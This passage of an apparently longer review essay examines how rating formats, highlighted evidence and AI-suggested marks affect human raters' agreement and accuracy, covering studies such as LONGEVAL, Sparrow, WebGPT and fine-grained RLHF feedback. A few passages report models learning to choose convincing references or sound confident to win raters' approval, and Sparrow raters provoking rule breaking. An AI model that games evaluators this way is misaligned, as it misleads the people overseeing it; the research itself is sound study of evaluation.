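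The methods in the table also resemble three of the four conditions. The single score resembles "neither", and G-Eval and GPTScore resemble "questions only". DeCE resembles "both", because its completeness check uses its own part of the gold answer. Separate questions alone added 0.07 to 0.13 to the correlation, and DeCE added 0.43. No method resembled "evidence only", so we can't calculate an interaction. DeCE also splits the answer into elements and writes new criteria for every question, and either could explain much of its lead.

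A more serious problem with the comparison is that the experts' standard was itself an F2 score, built like DeCE's from separate judgments of correctness and completeness. Single overall scores were therefore compared with a standard that no expert had produced by giving an overall score. Yu and colleagues chose F2 partly because DeCE matched the experts better on completeness (0.80) than on correctness (0.69), which favors DeCE further. The standard also rests on only 100 answers, each judged by one expert. The result shows that DeCE predicts this kind of expert label well, but it doesn't show that two-part labels are better than overall ones.

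DeCE still depends on its lists. When experts reviewed all 979 criteria, they changed about 12%, discarded 0.7% and added 2% for points the AI had missed. Few criteria were missing, but even one could be the equivalent of the emergency rule. The gold answers can also be incomplete, so DeCE may mark down an answer for citing a valid legal authority that isn't listed. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that shares authors with the original work, still uses the method.

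Separate criteria can also help when they are less closely tied to a gold answer. In *SCAN* (2025), the model DeepSeek-R1 was right 56.9% of the time when it gave a single score and 61.3% when it scored separate criteria. Accuracy was 64.7% when several different models took part in a preliminary comparison and 59.7% when only one did. These results are evidence against a general preference for overall judgments, and the spread between versions suggests that accuracy depends heavily on how a designer develops the criteria.

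### Rewriting the questions

If the criteria don't fit the label, the natural remedy is to rewrite them. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which experts tried this. The task was to classify sentences in business documents by the reason each one gives for buying something. Experts wrote nine yes-or-no criteria, and a panel of five language models applied them to 4,699 sentences.

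The panel disagreed particularly often on the criterion for reputation and recognition. Of the sentences that at least one model marked as meeting it, 34.0% split the panel three to two and only 13.7% received a unanimous vote. The criterion covered both credentials that a reader can verify, such as awards, and a vaguer positive image. Strict judges required proof, while lenient ones accepted an attractive description.

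The experts therefore divided the criterion in two. One new criterion covered only explicit credentials, and the other combined the image half with an existing criterion on perceived quality. The credentials criterion was slightly clearer, with near-even splits on 28.6% of the sentences where it came up, but it came up in only 1.8% of all sentences. The combined criterion had near-even splits 32.0% of the time, compared with 23.3% for the old quality criterion. Rair and colleagues say that changing the criteria moved the instability without eliminating it.

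These votes came from models, so human raters might have found the new questions easier or harder. In a separate test, five procurement experts each chose one overall category per sentence and agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.28. Many sentences give more than one reason to buy, such as speed and ease of use, and the experts had no instructions for choosing between them. Better criteria wouldn't have solved that, because the experts could choose only one category.

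Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried replacing the labels themselves with factual questions in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, which tests whether an AI agent in charge of others uses their material responsibly. In one task, the agent writes a court ruling after reading arguments that contain a planted error. In another, it writes a parliamentary report and should keep the limitations that witnesses attached to their claims. Three people labeled the results directly and often disagreed. One found that 14% of the cited claims had lost both limitations, and another found that 85% had.

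Under the new guideline for rulings, annotators answer whether the ruling follows the court record or the lawyer's version on the disputed point, and whether it states that the lawyer was wrong. A fixed rule then turns their answers into a label. In a small pilot, two new annotators agreed on the label for 6 of 10 rulings (a Cohen's kappa of 0.42) and 9 of 12 witness claims (0.50). The pilot shows that people can still disagree when the questions are factual and the rule is mechanical, but it can't show whether the questions improved agreement, because both the annotators and the samples were new.

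In one case from the same pilot, ratings of individual points favored one side, while overall judgments mostly favored the other. For each of four scientific papers, one reviewer had written specific comments and three reviewers on the other side had written generic ones. Two annotators checked four points from the specific reviewer and four from one of the other three. Over the four papers, they rated 13 and 11 of the specific reviewer's 16 points accurate, compared with 10 and 5 of the generic reviewer's. But when they judged each side as a whole, one annotator found the three generic reviewers better grounded on all four papers, and the other on three.

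The list of points covered only one of those three reviewers, while the overall judgment covered all three. The annotators may have found good arguments in the two reviews that the list left out, or the three-to-one majority may simply have swayed them.

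## Whether evidence picked out for each judgment helps raters

People who hold that questions and evidence must match make a prediction that researchers can test without changing the questions. If separate judgments help only when each has its own evidence, raters who already judge separately should become more accurate once somebody picks out the evidence for each judgment, so of the four conditions, "both" should beat "questions only". This prediction could fail even if matching matters, because dividing the evidence might make raters with a single question less accurate, and separate questions might only repair that damage.

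This kind of study can provide strong evidence against the matching view, but a positive result would support it only weakly. In the invented example of independent gains, "both" beats "questions only" by 3 points even though the interaction is zero.

### Judging a summary clause by clause

The closest thing to a test of both changes is *LONGEVAL* (2023), a study of summaries of long documents. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found only 44 in which people had rated any. In 37 of those, raters judged the whole summary at once, and in six they judged smaller pieces. The researchers then compared the two methods on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. Language models wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the others. Raters judged only faithfulness, meaning whether the source supports everything in the summary.

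Whole-summary raters gave a single faithfulness score. Clause raters answered yes or no for each clause, and the summary's score was the share of clauses that the source supported:

faithfulness = clauses judged supported / all clauses

Three people rated each summary under each method. The table shows the average standard deviation of their scores on a 100-point scale, so a lower number means closer agreement.

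| Source documents | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with less copying | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

(For the third row, the researchers stopped the models from copying long runs of words from the paper.)

The clause ratings were steadier, but both methods ranked the summarizing systems in the same order. Averaging probably explains part of the improvement. When Krishna and colleagues used only half of each rater's clauses, the standard deviation rose by 30% to 40%. If clause errors were independent, halving the number of clauses would raise it by about 41%. With 30% of the clauses or fewer, the clause ratings of biomedical summaries were less consistent than the whole-summary ratings. Each rater had a different random selection of clauses, which also adds to the spread,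 but the pattern suggests that making more judgments largely explains why clause raters agreed more.

### What each group of raters saw

The two groups also saw different displays. According to a footnote, the clause raters saw highlighted sentences in the source document, chosen to match the clause they were judging, and were warned not to rely on the highlights alone.

The whole-summary raters apparently had no highlights, since the descriptions of the story and biomedical rating tasks don't mention any. For the stories, Krishna and colleagues reused ratings from *SQuALITY* (2022), a dataset of stories and summaries. Its raters saw the full story, five questions about it and three summaries answering each question. They scored every summary from 1 to 100 for correctness, coverage and overall quality. For the biomedical papers, the instructions suggested spending 15 minutes reading the paper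 and five on each of its three summaries.

The fall from 14.0 to 7.8 therefore reflects changes in both the questions and the evidence. The raters also differed, since some who rated whole story summaries had helped write the dataset, while the clause raters had passed a screening test for spotting errors. The story raters already scored correctness separately from coverage, so the comparison changes the unit of judgment but not the criterion.

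A second experiment tested the effect of the highlights alone. Krishna and colleagues took human-written story summaries and altered 50 clauses by swapping a name or reversing a statement, then adjusted the rest of the summary to be consistent with the error. Raters judged these clauses and 50 unaltered ones. They worked with no highlights, with highlights from the best of eight automatic methods, or with highlights the researchers had chosen by hand.

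| Highlights | Label accuracy | Fleiss' kappa | Median time per clause | Time on the first five clauses, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 s | 115.6 s |
| Automatic | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 s | 84.6 s |
| Hand-picked | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 s | 60.4 s |

In a separate check, the automatic method's top three sentences included the right one only 61% of the time. But hand-picked highlights did no better, so poor selection can't explain the result.

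With clauses in place of criteria, the two experiments cover the four conditions like this:

| Condition | First experiment: spread between raters | Second experiment: label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14.0 | Not tested |
| Questions only | Not tested | 93% |
| Evidence only | Not tested | Not tested |
| Both | 7.8 | 92% |

Nobody rated a whole summary with highlights, and no outcome has figures for more than two conditions, so we can't calculate an interaction between splitting and highlighting. In the second experiment, raters with highlights agreed slightly less than raters without them, so highlights are unlikely to have produced the large gain in agreement in the first. That gain more likely came from splitting the summary, or from the differences in raters and answer formats.

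### Why the highlights may have made no difference

The baseline was 93%, so the largest possible gain was 7 points. If we treat each of the 100 clauses as one independent observation, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is also about 7 points. The experiment could have missed a real gain of 3 or 4 points.

That baseline was high partly because the raters were skilled. On a similar screening test, freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, compared with 62% for crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Highlights might be more helpful to people who struggle to find errors without them.

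The errors were also easy to expose with highlights, because a swapped name contradicts a particular sentence that can be highlighted. Models also invent events that appear nowhere in the source, and no single sentence can show that such an event is invented. Krishna and colleagues asked five of the clause raters from the first experiment about the highlights. Four said the highlights were only sometimes useful, and three said they could not replace reading the whole document. To mark a clause as wrong with any confidence, raters had to search beyond the highlights, often with keywords.

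Hand-picked highlights nearly halved the time raters spent on each of the first five clauses from a story, but the saving disappeared once they had judged many clauses and knew the story. A rater using a form with three criteria answers only three questions about the fever reply before moving on, and so never reaches that later stage. Krishna and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the first few clauses, so we don't know whether the highlights also reduced errors early on.

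Finally, raters judged every clause only on faithfulness, so the experiment couldn't show whether sorted evidence weakens the halo effect, in which a general impression influences ratings on separate criteria.

### Highlights for one screening question

A larger experiment found a clearer benefit in speed and again none in accuracy. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers one of three screening questions:

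- Does this abstract describe a study involving older adults?
- Does this abstract describe a study of technology for online social interaction?
- Is this Amazon review about a book?

The researchers collected highlights from other workers and graded them by whether they would help someone answer the question. They then assigned 1,337 workers to six conditions. One group had no highlights. Four groups had useful highlights on 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the texts, with unhelpful or misleading ones on the rest. The sixth group saw several people's highlights merged, with the most frequently highlighted words standing out. All six groups could read the full text.

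| Question | Median accuracy, no highlights | Median accuracy, all useful | Result for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults | 67% | 78% | No significant saving |
| Social technology | 67% | 67% | Significant saving |
| Book reviews | 94% | 94% | Significant saving |

Accuracy for older adults didn't differ significantly across the six conditions (p = .51), despite the 11-point difference in medians. Medians are imprecise here because each worker judged only about eight texts on this question. The significance tests, which use every worker's score, showed no improvement over the baseline on any question.

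Ramírez and colleagues then made the social technology task harder by using only long abstracts, 83% of which had useful highlights. With six abstracts to a page, highlights cut the median decision time by 44%, from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds. With twice as many pages, they cut it by 34%. Median accuracy was 67% throughout. In the version with longer pages, only 23% of workers assigned no highlights took the job, compared with 41% of those assigned highlights. The workers who stayed without highlights may have been unusually committed, which could hide a gain in accuracy from highlights.

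These results fit poorly with the claim that raters use general impressions because searching is tedious. Highlights made searching much quicker, but the workers' answers didn't improve. Perhaps people paid by the item used the time they saved to finish sooner, not to answer more carefully. But each worker answered only one question about each text, so, as with the clauses, there was no second score that a general impression could distort.

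The results also differ from those of the DeepMind study, in which quotations raised accuracy on difficult sentences. Those raters would otherwise have had to search the web, whereas the crowdworkers already had everything on the screen. The quotations supplied missing facts, but the matching view depends on raters being helped by having visible facts pointed out to them.

### When the highlighted evidence is bad

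Bad highlights can make raters less accurate than no highlights. On the book reviews, workers whose highlights were useful only a third of the time did significantly worse than every other group, including the one with no highlights. On social technology, the only significant difference was between all useful highlights and none. The comparison with unassisted workers supports a finding of harm only for book reviews, although Ramírez and colleagues describe the harm as consistent across all three questions.

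Highlights that were never useful did less damage than a mixture of useful and useless ones. Workers on the social technology question who saw only unhelpful highlights took a median of 18.5 seconds, compared with 32.5 for the unassisted group. The researchers suspect that these workers learned to ignore the highlights and look elsewhere, which is harder to do when some of the highlights are useful.

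Scores for individual abstracts show a similar but less consistent pattern. Ramírez and colleagues used F1, which combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives that people find. On abstracts with misleading highlights, F1 was 0.33 when none of the highlights were useful, 0.18 when a third were, and 0.55 when two-thirds were. Unassisted workers scored 0.72 across all the abstracts. The groups contain different abstracts, so differences in difficulty could explain some of these gaps.

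The researchers also tried three automatic highlighters. Only 18% to 62% of the highlights were useful, depending on the method and the question, and none of the highlighters significantly improved accuracy. One, a question-answering model, always returned a passage, even when the text contained no relevant evidence. For example, if an abstract had nothing to do with social technology, the model still highlighted words that sounded related.

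That behavior would be dangerous when a reply omits something. Suppose the fever reply lacks a warning about emergency care but tells parents to "contact a doctor if you are worried". A system that has to highlight something might choose that line, and a hurried rater might accept it as the warning. A system that highlights evidence for completeness therefore needs a way to show that nothing matches.

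### Starting from somebody else's marks

Translation researchers have tried a stronger form of help, in which an AI marks suspected errors before the rater starts. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) used the same 13 English–German entries as the original study of Error Span Annotation. An AI based on GPT-4 marked suspected errors as minor or major. Professional translators could delete, change or add marks before giving the passage an overall score.

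| Measure | No assistance | Starting from the AI's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per passage | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score out of 100 | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two raters' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between a rater's own scores, two months apart | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Planted errors that raters marked | 56% | 71% |
| Corrupted passages scored below the originals | 86% | 76% |

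Raters may have agreed more because they detected errors better, or because they anchored on the same starting marks. The AI alone marked 1.51 errors per passage, close to the assisted raters' 1.63. People who see the same marks should give more similar scores even if the marks are wrong. Likewise, a rater who scores a passage again after two months and sees the same marks should give a score closer to their first.

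The planted errors help separate these explanations, because the researchers made sure the AI left them unmarked. Raters who merely approved the AI's work would have missed them. The assisted raters found more of them than the unassisted raters did, so they were still reading the translation. But they were less likely to score the corrupted version lower. Perhaps a passage already covered in marks looked bad enough that one more error mattered less.

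Zouhar and colleagues also found that assisted scores tracked the contest's original expert ratings more closely than unassisted scores did. Shared anchoring can't explain the improvement, because those experts had not seen the AI's marks, but raters copying a fairly accurate AI could. The AI's marks and the assisted raters both ranked a GPT-4 translation first, and the researchers warn that a GPT-4 judge may favor it. Besides pointing to evidence, an AI's mark gives a verdict that something is wrong, so it is closer to the verdicts that caused over-reliance in the DeepMind study than to a highlighted sentence in a guideline.

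*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) has a better test for anchoring. At Google, professional translators revised their own marks, another person's or an AI's. The researchers then measured agreement between groups with no rater in common. For example, they compared marks that one translator had made and revised with marks made by a second translator and revised by a third. The two sets had no shared starting point that could raise their agreement.

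Two sets of revised marks still agreed more often than two sets of first-pass marks on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another. Agreement rose from 52.6% to 56.6% for Chinese–English and from 57.2% to 65.9% for English–German. This is good evidence that revision did more than spread one person's opinion. But it took twice the work, and a second look seems useful in itself. Translators who revised their own marks added 30% to 41% more error marks, even though they saw no new evidence.

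Starting from an AI's marks took raters no extra time. It also raised their agreement with marks that two other people had made and revised without AI, from 53.0% to 55.2% for Chinese–English and from 57.9% to 63.0% for English–German. Anchoring on shared marks can't explain this gain either, but raters simply accepting accurate suggestions could.

To test how readily raters accept incorrect marks, Riley and colleagues added false error marks where three earlier raters had marked nothing. Raters revising these annotations left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. Most raters caught nearly all of them, but one English–German rater kept 78.8%, so a low average doesn't rule out individual raters who accept most false marks.

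The value of an AI's marks also depends on how thorough the raters already are. Zouhar's unassisted raters marked less than a third as many errors as the AI, so most of the assisted group's final marks came from the AI. Riley's translators marked 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems. When they started from an AI's marks, they marked about 1.7 new errors for each existing one in Chinese–English and 2.0 in English–German.

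### Evidence sorted by criterion in medical research

Medical researchers already use tools that select evidence for each criterion. When they review a clinical trial, they judge several possible sources of bias separately, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments and whether patients knew which treatment they had. Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, tested RobotReviewer, which highlights passages and suggests a verdict for each of four such criteria.

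The 41 volunteers assessed two trial reports with the tool and two without it, answering the same four questions each time. The study therefore compares "questions only" with "both", except that the tool also offered verdicts. Soboczenski and colleagues found that assessments took 25% less time with the tool, after adjusting for differences between people. Volunteers accepted 91% of its verdicts and left 62% of its highlights unchanged. The study had no gold labels, so the 91% could reflect an accurate tool, over-reliance or both. One commenter worried that highlights might distract people from examining the whole paper.

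Later tools raise the same problem. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (2025) describes a tool that highlights passages for each criterion a paper must meet to enter a review, with an AI's explanation beside each one. In a pilot with three experts, agreement with the system was 91% and review time fell from 20 minutes per article to under one. Nobody can read a full article in under a minute, so the experts must have relied almost entirely on the passages the system chose. If the system missed the decisive passage, they would have had little chance of noticing.

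Two studies from 2026 report gains in accuracy. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), research coordinators who collected details from trial protocols item by item scored significantly higher with AI help and finished sooner. A larger randomized trial by Parikh, Kolla and Beothy, in *Nature Communications*, tested AI help for staff who check cancer patients' records against the entry criteria for clinical trials. Staff working alone were right 71.1% of the time, and Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that staff with AI were more accurate than either staff or AI alone. The improvement was modest, and the time per record hardly changed (37.4 minutes compared with 37.8).

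In that trial, AI help improved accuracy most for biomarkers, cancer stage and response to treatment. Parikh and colleagues attribute limited results on some other criteria to automation bias, or over-reliance. This fits the view that no format suits every label. But the AI extracted information for the staff, so the trial can't show how much they would have gained from seeing the relevant passages and reaching their own answers.

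The study closest to the fever reply's problem is *CARE* (2026), because it deals with omissions. Its system compares a medical summary with the source document and flags source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out. Three clinicians, all co-authors, reviewed 25 documents each. The researchers measured coverage as:

coverage = |T ∩ (Y ∪ S)| / |T|

T is the set of true omissions, Y is what the clinician highlighted, and S is what the system flagged. An omission counts as covered if the clinician highlights it or the system flags it, whether or not the clinician looks at the flag. If a summary has ten omissions, the clinician highlights three, and the system flags four others, coverage is 70% with the system and 30% without it.

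The clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review with or without the system, which added about 25 flags of its own. Only 17.7% of the flags matched a true omission by the study's gold labels, as did 15.2% of the clinicians' own highlights. The researchers saved the clinicians' edited summaries, and counting the omissions that clinicians corrected would be a better test of whether the flags helped.

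## Whether higher agreement means more accurate labels

Much of the case for separate questions comes from studies that measured agreement. Metwally and McDuff reported that raters agreed more when they answered narrow yes-or-no questions, and Krishna and colleagues reported that scores varied less when raters judged summaries clause by clause. Neither comparison measured human raters' accuracy against gold labels. The value of these results as evidence depends on whether raters who agree more are also right more often.

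### Errors that raters share

Suppose two raters label replies as acceptable or unacceptable. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 64% of replies (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Because there are only two possible labels, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree on 68% of replies in total.

Now suppose two other raters perfectly apply a rubric that leaves out emergency care. Both pass the 25% of replies that should fail only on emergency care, so they agree on every reply but label 75% of them correctly. Replacing the first pair of raters with the second would raise agreement by 32 percentage points and lower accuracy by 5.

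For yes-or-no labels, a simple formula connects the two measures:

average error rate = disagreement rate / 2 + share of items both raters get wrong

The first term is half the disagreement rate, because exactly one rater is wrong whenever the two disagree. The second term is the rate at which both are wrong. The formula gives 32% / 2 + 4% = 20% for the first pair and 0 + 25% = 25% for the second.

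Low agreement is therefore evidence of inaccurate labels. If raters disagree on 32% of items, they must be wrong at least 16% of the time on average. High agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because raters can make the same errors. If a new form raises agreement by 10 points and the rate of shared errors stays the same, accuracy rises by 5 points. It falls if the rate of shared errors grows by more than 5 points.

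Agreement rises with accuracy when raters make independent errors and are right more than half the time. If two raters are each right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| Accuracy of each rater | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 52% | 58% | 68% | 82% | 90.5% |

Raters' errors are plausibly independent when they are slips, such as a skipped line or a lapse of attention, but much less plausibly so when they are caused by something every rater sees, such as a misleading definition or a gap in the rubric.

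Divided evidence can cause shared errors too. When raters read three undivided documents, some will find the guideline's paragraph on babies under three months and others will miss it, so their labels will differ. If the person who sorts the evidence leaves that paragraph out, every rater misses it and the disagreement disappears. Agreement is therefore an especially poor guide to accuracy in the "both" condition, where raters share a list of questions and a selection of passages.

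### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an experiment in which raters made shared errors of this kind. Crowdworkers marked whether a model's answers contained each of several types of error. Hidden instructions made the model sound cautious in some answers and assertive in others. The researchers then checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out the model's refusals.

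| Style of answer | Raters found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As answers sounded more confident, the raters found fewer errors and the researchers found more. Even if every error the raters marked was real, they caught only about 9% of the errors in assertive answers, compared with 57% in cautious ones. The researchers checked no more than about 60 answers in each style, so the order of the styles in their column is uncertain, but the gap between their figure and the raters' for assertive answers is too large to be noise.

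Two panels of raters who each marked 2.2% of the assertive answers would agree on at least 95.6% of them, even if they never marked the same one. Yet if the researchers were right, each panel would be wrong about at least 22% of the answers. Correcting for chance, as kappa does, would help detect panels that marked answers at random, but not panels that missed the same errors.

These raters had a separate question about factual errors and instructions to use Wikipedia or Google, but the question alone evidently didn't make them check carefully. In another test, Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers next to the wrong request, which makes an answer irrelevant but no less true. Raters still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched answers, which suggests a halo effect. This is evidence against the view that separate questions are enough. No group had evidence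 sorted by question, so the study can't show whether that would have helped. Raters judging news summaries had the whole article on the screen, while those judging answers to how-to questions had no source text.

A different group of raters gave each answer one overall score from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered these scores, and found that refusing a reasonable request lowered them most and factual errors lowered them much less. They conclude that overall scores underrate factual accuracy. They may be right, but their estimate relies on the first group's error labels. If those labels missed most of the factual errors, the estimate would understate how much factual errors lowered the scores.

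### Whether systems keep the same ranking

A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better can tolerate some wrong labels, as long as the better model still scores higher. Some studies therefore check whether a new format preserves the ranking of systems. Krishna and colleagues found that splitting summaries into clauses did. This is a weak test of accuracy, because a ranking can stay the same despite many errors of one kind but only a few of another.

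Suppose 70% of model A's replies are acceptable and 60% of model B's. A rater who mislabels a random 20% of replies will pass 62% of A's and 56% of B's, and so will rank the models correctly. A second rater makes no mistakes about A but accepts half of B's unacceptable replies because B sounds confident. This rater passes 70% of A's replies and 80% of B's, and so ranks B above A, despite labeling 90% of replies correctly compared with the first rater's 80%.

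Hosking and colleagues also had some raters give only an overall score and others check for errors before giving one, which allows a rough comparison of rankings with and without separate questions. In the first experiment, raters who gave only an overall score put the Falcon 40B model first, with 3.79 to MPT 30B's 3.76. Those who checked for errors put MPT first, with 3.77 to Falcon's 3.66, and put human-written answers last, where the other group had put them third. In the second experiment, the two groups ranked the five models in the same order, apart from one tie.

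So the questions may have changed one ranking. But some of these gaps are only hundredths of a point, and nobody knows the correct order. The raters who checked for errors were also told to look facts up and earned twice as much per pair of answers, so the questions weren't the only difference.

### Whether a model trained on the labels improves

Developers often judge labels by training a model on them and seeing whether the model improves. Three early projects in human-feedback training collected detailed judgments, but none shows that these judgments were more accurate.

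In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with quoted references. Raters saw two answers, each with its own quotations. In the full procedure, they rated the trustworthiness of the references, marked how well each claim was supported, compared the answers on criteria such as coherence, and then chose the more useful answer overall. They didn't have to research whether the claims were true.

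Nakano and colleagues argue that showing raters sources makes their feedback more accurate, because checking a claim against a source is easier than checking it from scratch. But a source can support a false claim. In one failure they report, the model wrote that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought. Two raters who trusted the source for a claim like that would agree that it was supported, and both would be wrong if the label was meant to measure truth. Nakano and colleagues also warn that training on such labels rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing.

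Only the final choice went into training. The researchers tried making the reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices, also predict some of the other marks, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy. The marking could still have helped raters choose more carefully. For most of the project, every step before the final choice was compulsory on 10% of tasks and optional on the rest, so comparing choices between the two kinds of task could have shown whether it did. The published account of the procedure doesn't include that comparison. It also doesn't isolate the effect of showing evidence, because all the raters had references.

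The second project was Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave raters two jobs. In the first, raters chose the best of several responses, some of which came with a short excerpt from a web page. Before choosing, they said whether each response was plausible and whether the excerpt supported it. In the second, they tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule, such as not offering financial advice, and then recorded whether it had.

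One of their comparisons changed little except the questions. Raters judged the same dialogues against a list of specific rules about harm and against one general rule forbidding harmful statements. The researchers merged the specific answers into a single label for whether the chatbot had broken any of the rules. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 for the merged label and 0.37 for the general rule. The evidence and its display were the same in both cases, so asking separate questions seems to have raised agreement.

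But nobody measured whether the labels were accurate. The specific rules also missed some harms, which appeared in at least 19 of the 566 dialogues (about 3%) where raters tried to provoke harm of any kind.

Training results from the Sparrow chatbot suggest that overall choices also miss problems. Training on raters' choices alone made the chatbot's responses more popular but made it break more rules. Adding labels for specific rules reduced the violations. Glaese and colleagues point out that many of the people choosing responses had never worked with the rules, so they may have picked rule-breaking responses without realizing it. However, the rule labels came from different conversations, in which people were trying to provoke the chatbot, so the new material could explain some of the improvement. The test also counted violations of the same rules used in training.

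In a further test, a classifier that read the text of each rule detected violations better than one that only predicted whether a dialogue broke any rule. Given one dialogue with a violation and one without, the first classifier would rank them correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the second. Both learned from the same labels, so the result shows that using detailed labels this way helps a classifier, but not that detailed questions produce better labels.

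The third project, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), compared detailed and overall labels more directly. One group of crowdworkers did two tasks with the same Wikipedia passages. In the detailed task, they marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text in an answer, claims that the passages contradicted or didn't support, and sentences in the passages with information the answer had left out. In the overall task, they chose the better of two answers by considering every error they could find, but didn't mark the errors. Each task took about six minutes per question.

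Workers agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% of the time on whether an answer was missing information. Wu and colleagues report lower agreement on overall choices but give no figure. Workers labeled 75% of the answers incomplete, so they would often have agreed by chance, and correcting for this gives a kappa of about 0.6 for missing information.

The researchers then trained one model on each kind of label and had the same workers compare the results on 200 questions. Workers preferred the model trained on the detailed labels on 61 questions and the other model on 49, with 90 ties. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise more than a quarter of the time. The detailed-label model had a clearer advantage on completeness, winning 19.5% of comparisons and losing 9.5%.

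Even the clearer result doesn't show that the detailed labels were more accurate. With detailed labels, the model received feedback on individual phrases and sentences, while overall choices produced one reward at the end of each answer. Wu and colleagues tested this difference separately, using an automatic toxicity detector in place of human labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's toxicity score was 0.130 with one reward at the end and 0.081 with a reward after each sentence. Changing the timing of feedback can therefore improve a model without any change in raters' accuracy.

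Reward models were also better at predicting which answer was more complete (70.9% accuracy) than which was preferred overall (57.2%). But predictable labels can still be wrong. If raters always chose the more confident answer, a reward model could learn to predict their choices almost perfectly.

A chatbot trained on those choices would sound more confident, and raters with the same bias would call the change an improvement. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary signs of this. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models with similar overall scores. The models differed in many other ways, so the training may not be the cause.

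Later work hasn't made it easy to trace a model's improvement to the accuracy of its labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues as confirmation that labels for separate aspects of an answer outperform overall ones. But better training results could still reflect the extra detail in the labels rather than greater accuracy. Training has also become more complicated, so a developer who changes the labels and gets a better model has more possible explanations to rule out. Lambert describes learning from preferences as one component among several, alongside imitating example answers and training with rewards for answers that can be checked automatically.

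### What accuracy means for a preference

Measuring accuracy requires a gold label, and it isn't obvious what the label should be when raters say which reply they prefer. Raters can hardly be wrong about their own preferences, but a developer usually wants to learn something else from them. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play.

Raters can serve as *extensions* of the designers, applying the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. OpenAI's InstructGPT project used raters this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Raters can also serve as sources of *evidence* about something beyond the designers' own views, such as a medical fact or what a community finds offensive. Finally, a representative group of raters can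 serve as *authorities* who help decide how the model should behave, and their decision counts because of whom they represent.

The table applies this distinction to accuracy, using Coyne's examples.

| Role | Example | What the labels should match | Is high agreement a good sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | The designers' judgment | Yes, if errors are independent |
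| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | The facts | Yes, if errors are independent |
| Evidence about a community | Are these song lyrics offensive? | The range of opinion in the community | Not necessarily |
| Authority | Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? | Nothing outside the group's decision | Not necessarily |

When labels are meant to show what a community thinks, higher agreement can mean lower accuracy. If 60% of people find a reply offensive, two people chosen at random will agree about it only 52% of the time. Instructions that led every rater to call it offensive would raise agreement to 100% but hide the views of the other 40%.

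The same label can also be accurate for one purpose and inaccurate for another. Hosking and colleagues told the raters who gave overall scores to imagine being the user and say how happy they would be with the answer. A high score for a confident but false answer may accurately reflect that happiness, but it is a poor guide to whether the answer is true. In Zhang's tests of AI judges, the best and worst formats even changed places when the gold label no longer required a complete answer.

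Coyne recommends splitting rating into separate dimensions and choosing the raters, instructions and checks for each one to suit the raters' role. For the fever reply, clinicians could judge whether it includes the emergency rule, and the developer could check their labels against the guideline. The developer could decide for itself how warm the reply should sound and train raters to apply that decision. An overall preference between two replies mixes these questions, so two raters can disagree without either being wrong. Coyne also suggests that some of the low agreement in published studies may come from vague instructions that leave raters unsure whether to follow company policy or their own views.

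This is a reason to ask separate questions even if they don't make raters more accurate, because a developer can then check each answer against the right standard. Coyne accepts that somebody still has to decide how much each dimension counts when the answers are combined, and that there could be a case for basing that decision on evidence or leaving it to designers or a representative group. A developer might decide that no amount of warmth makes up for a missing emergency warning, and raters who all apply that rule will agree whether or not the rule is good.

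## An experiment that would separate the two effects

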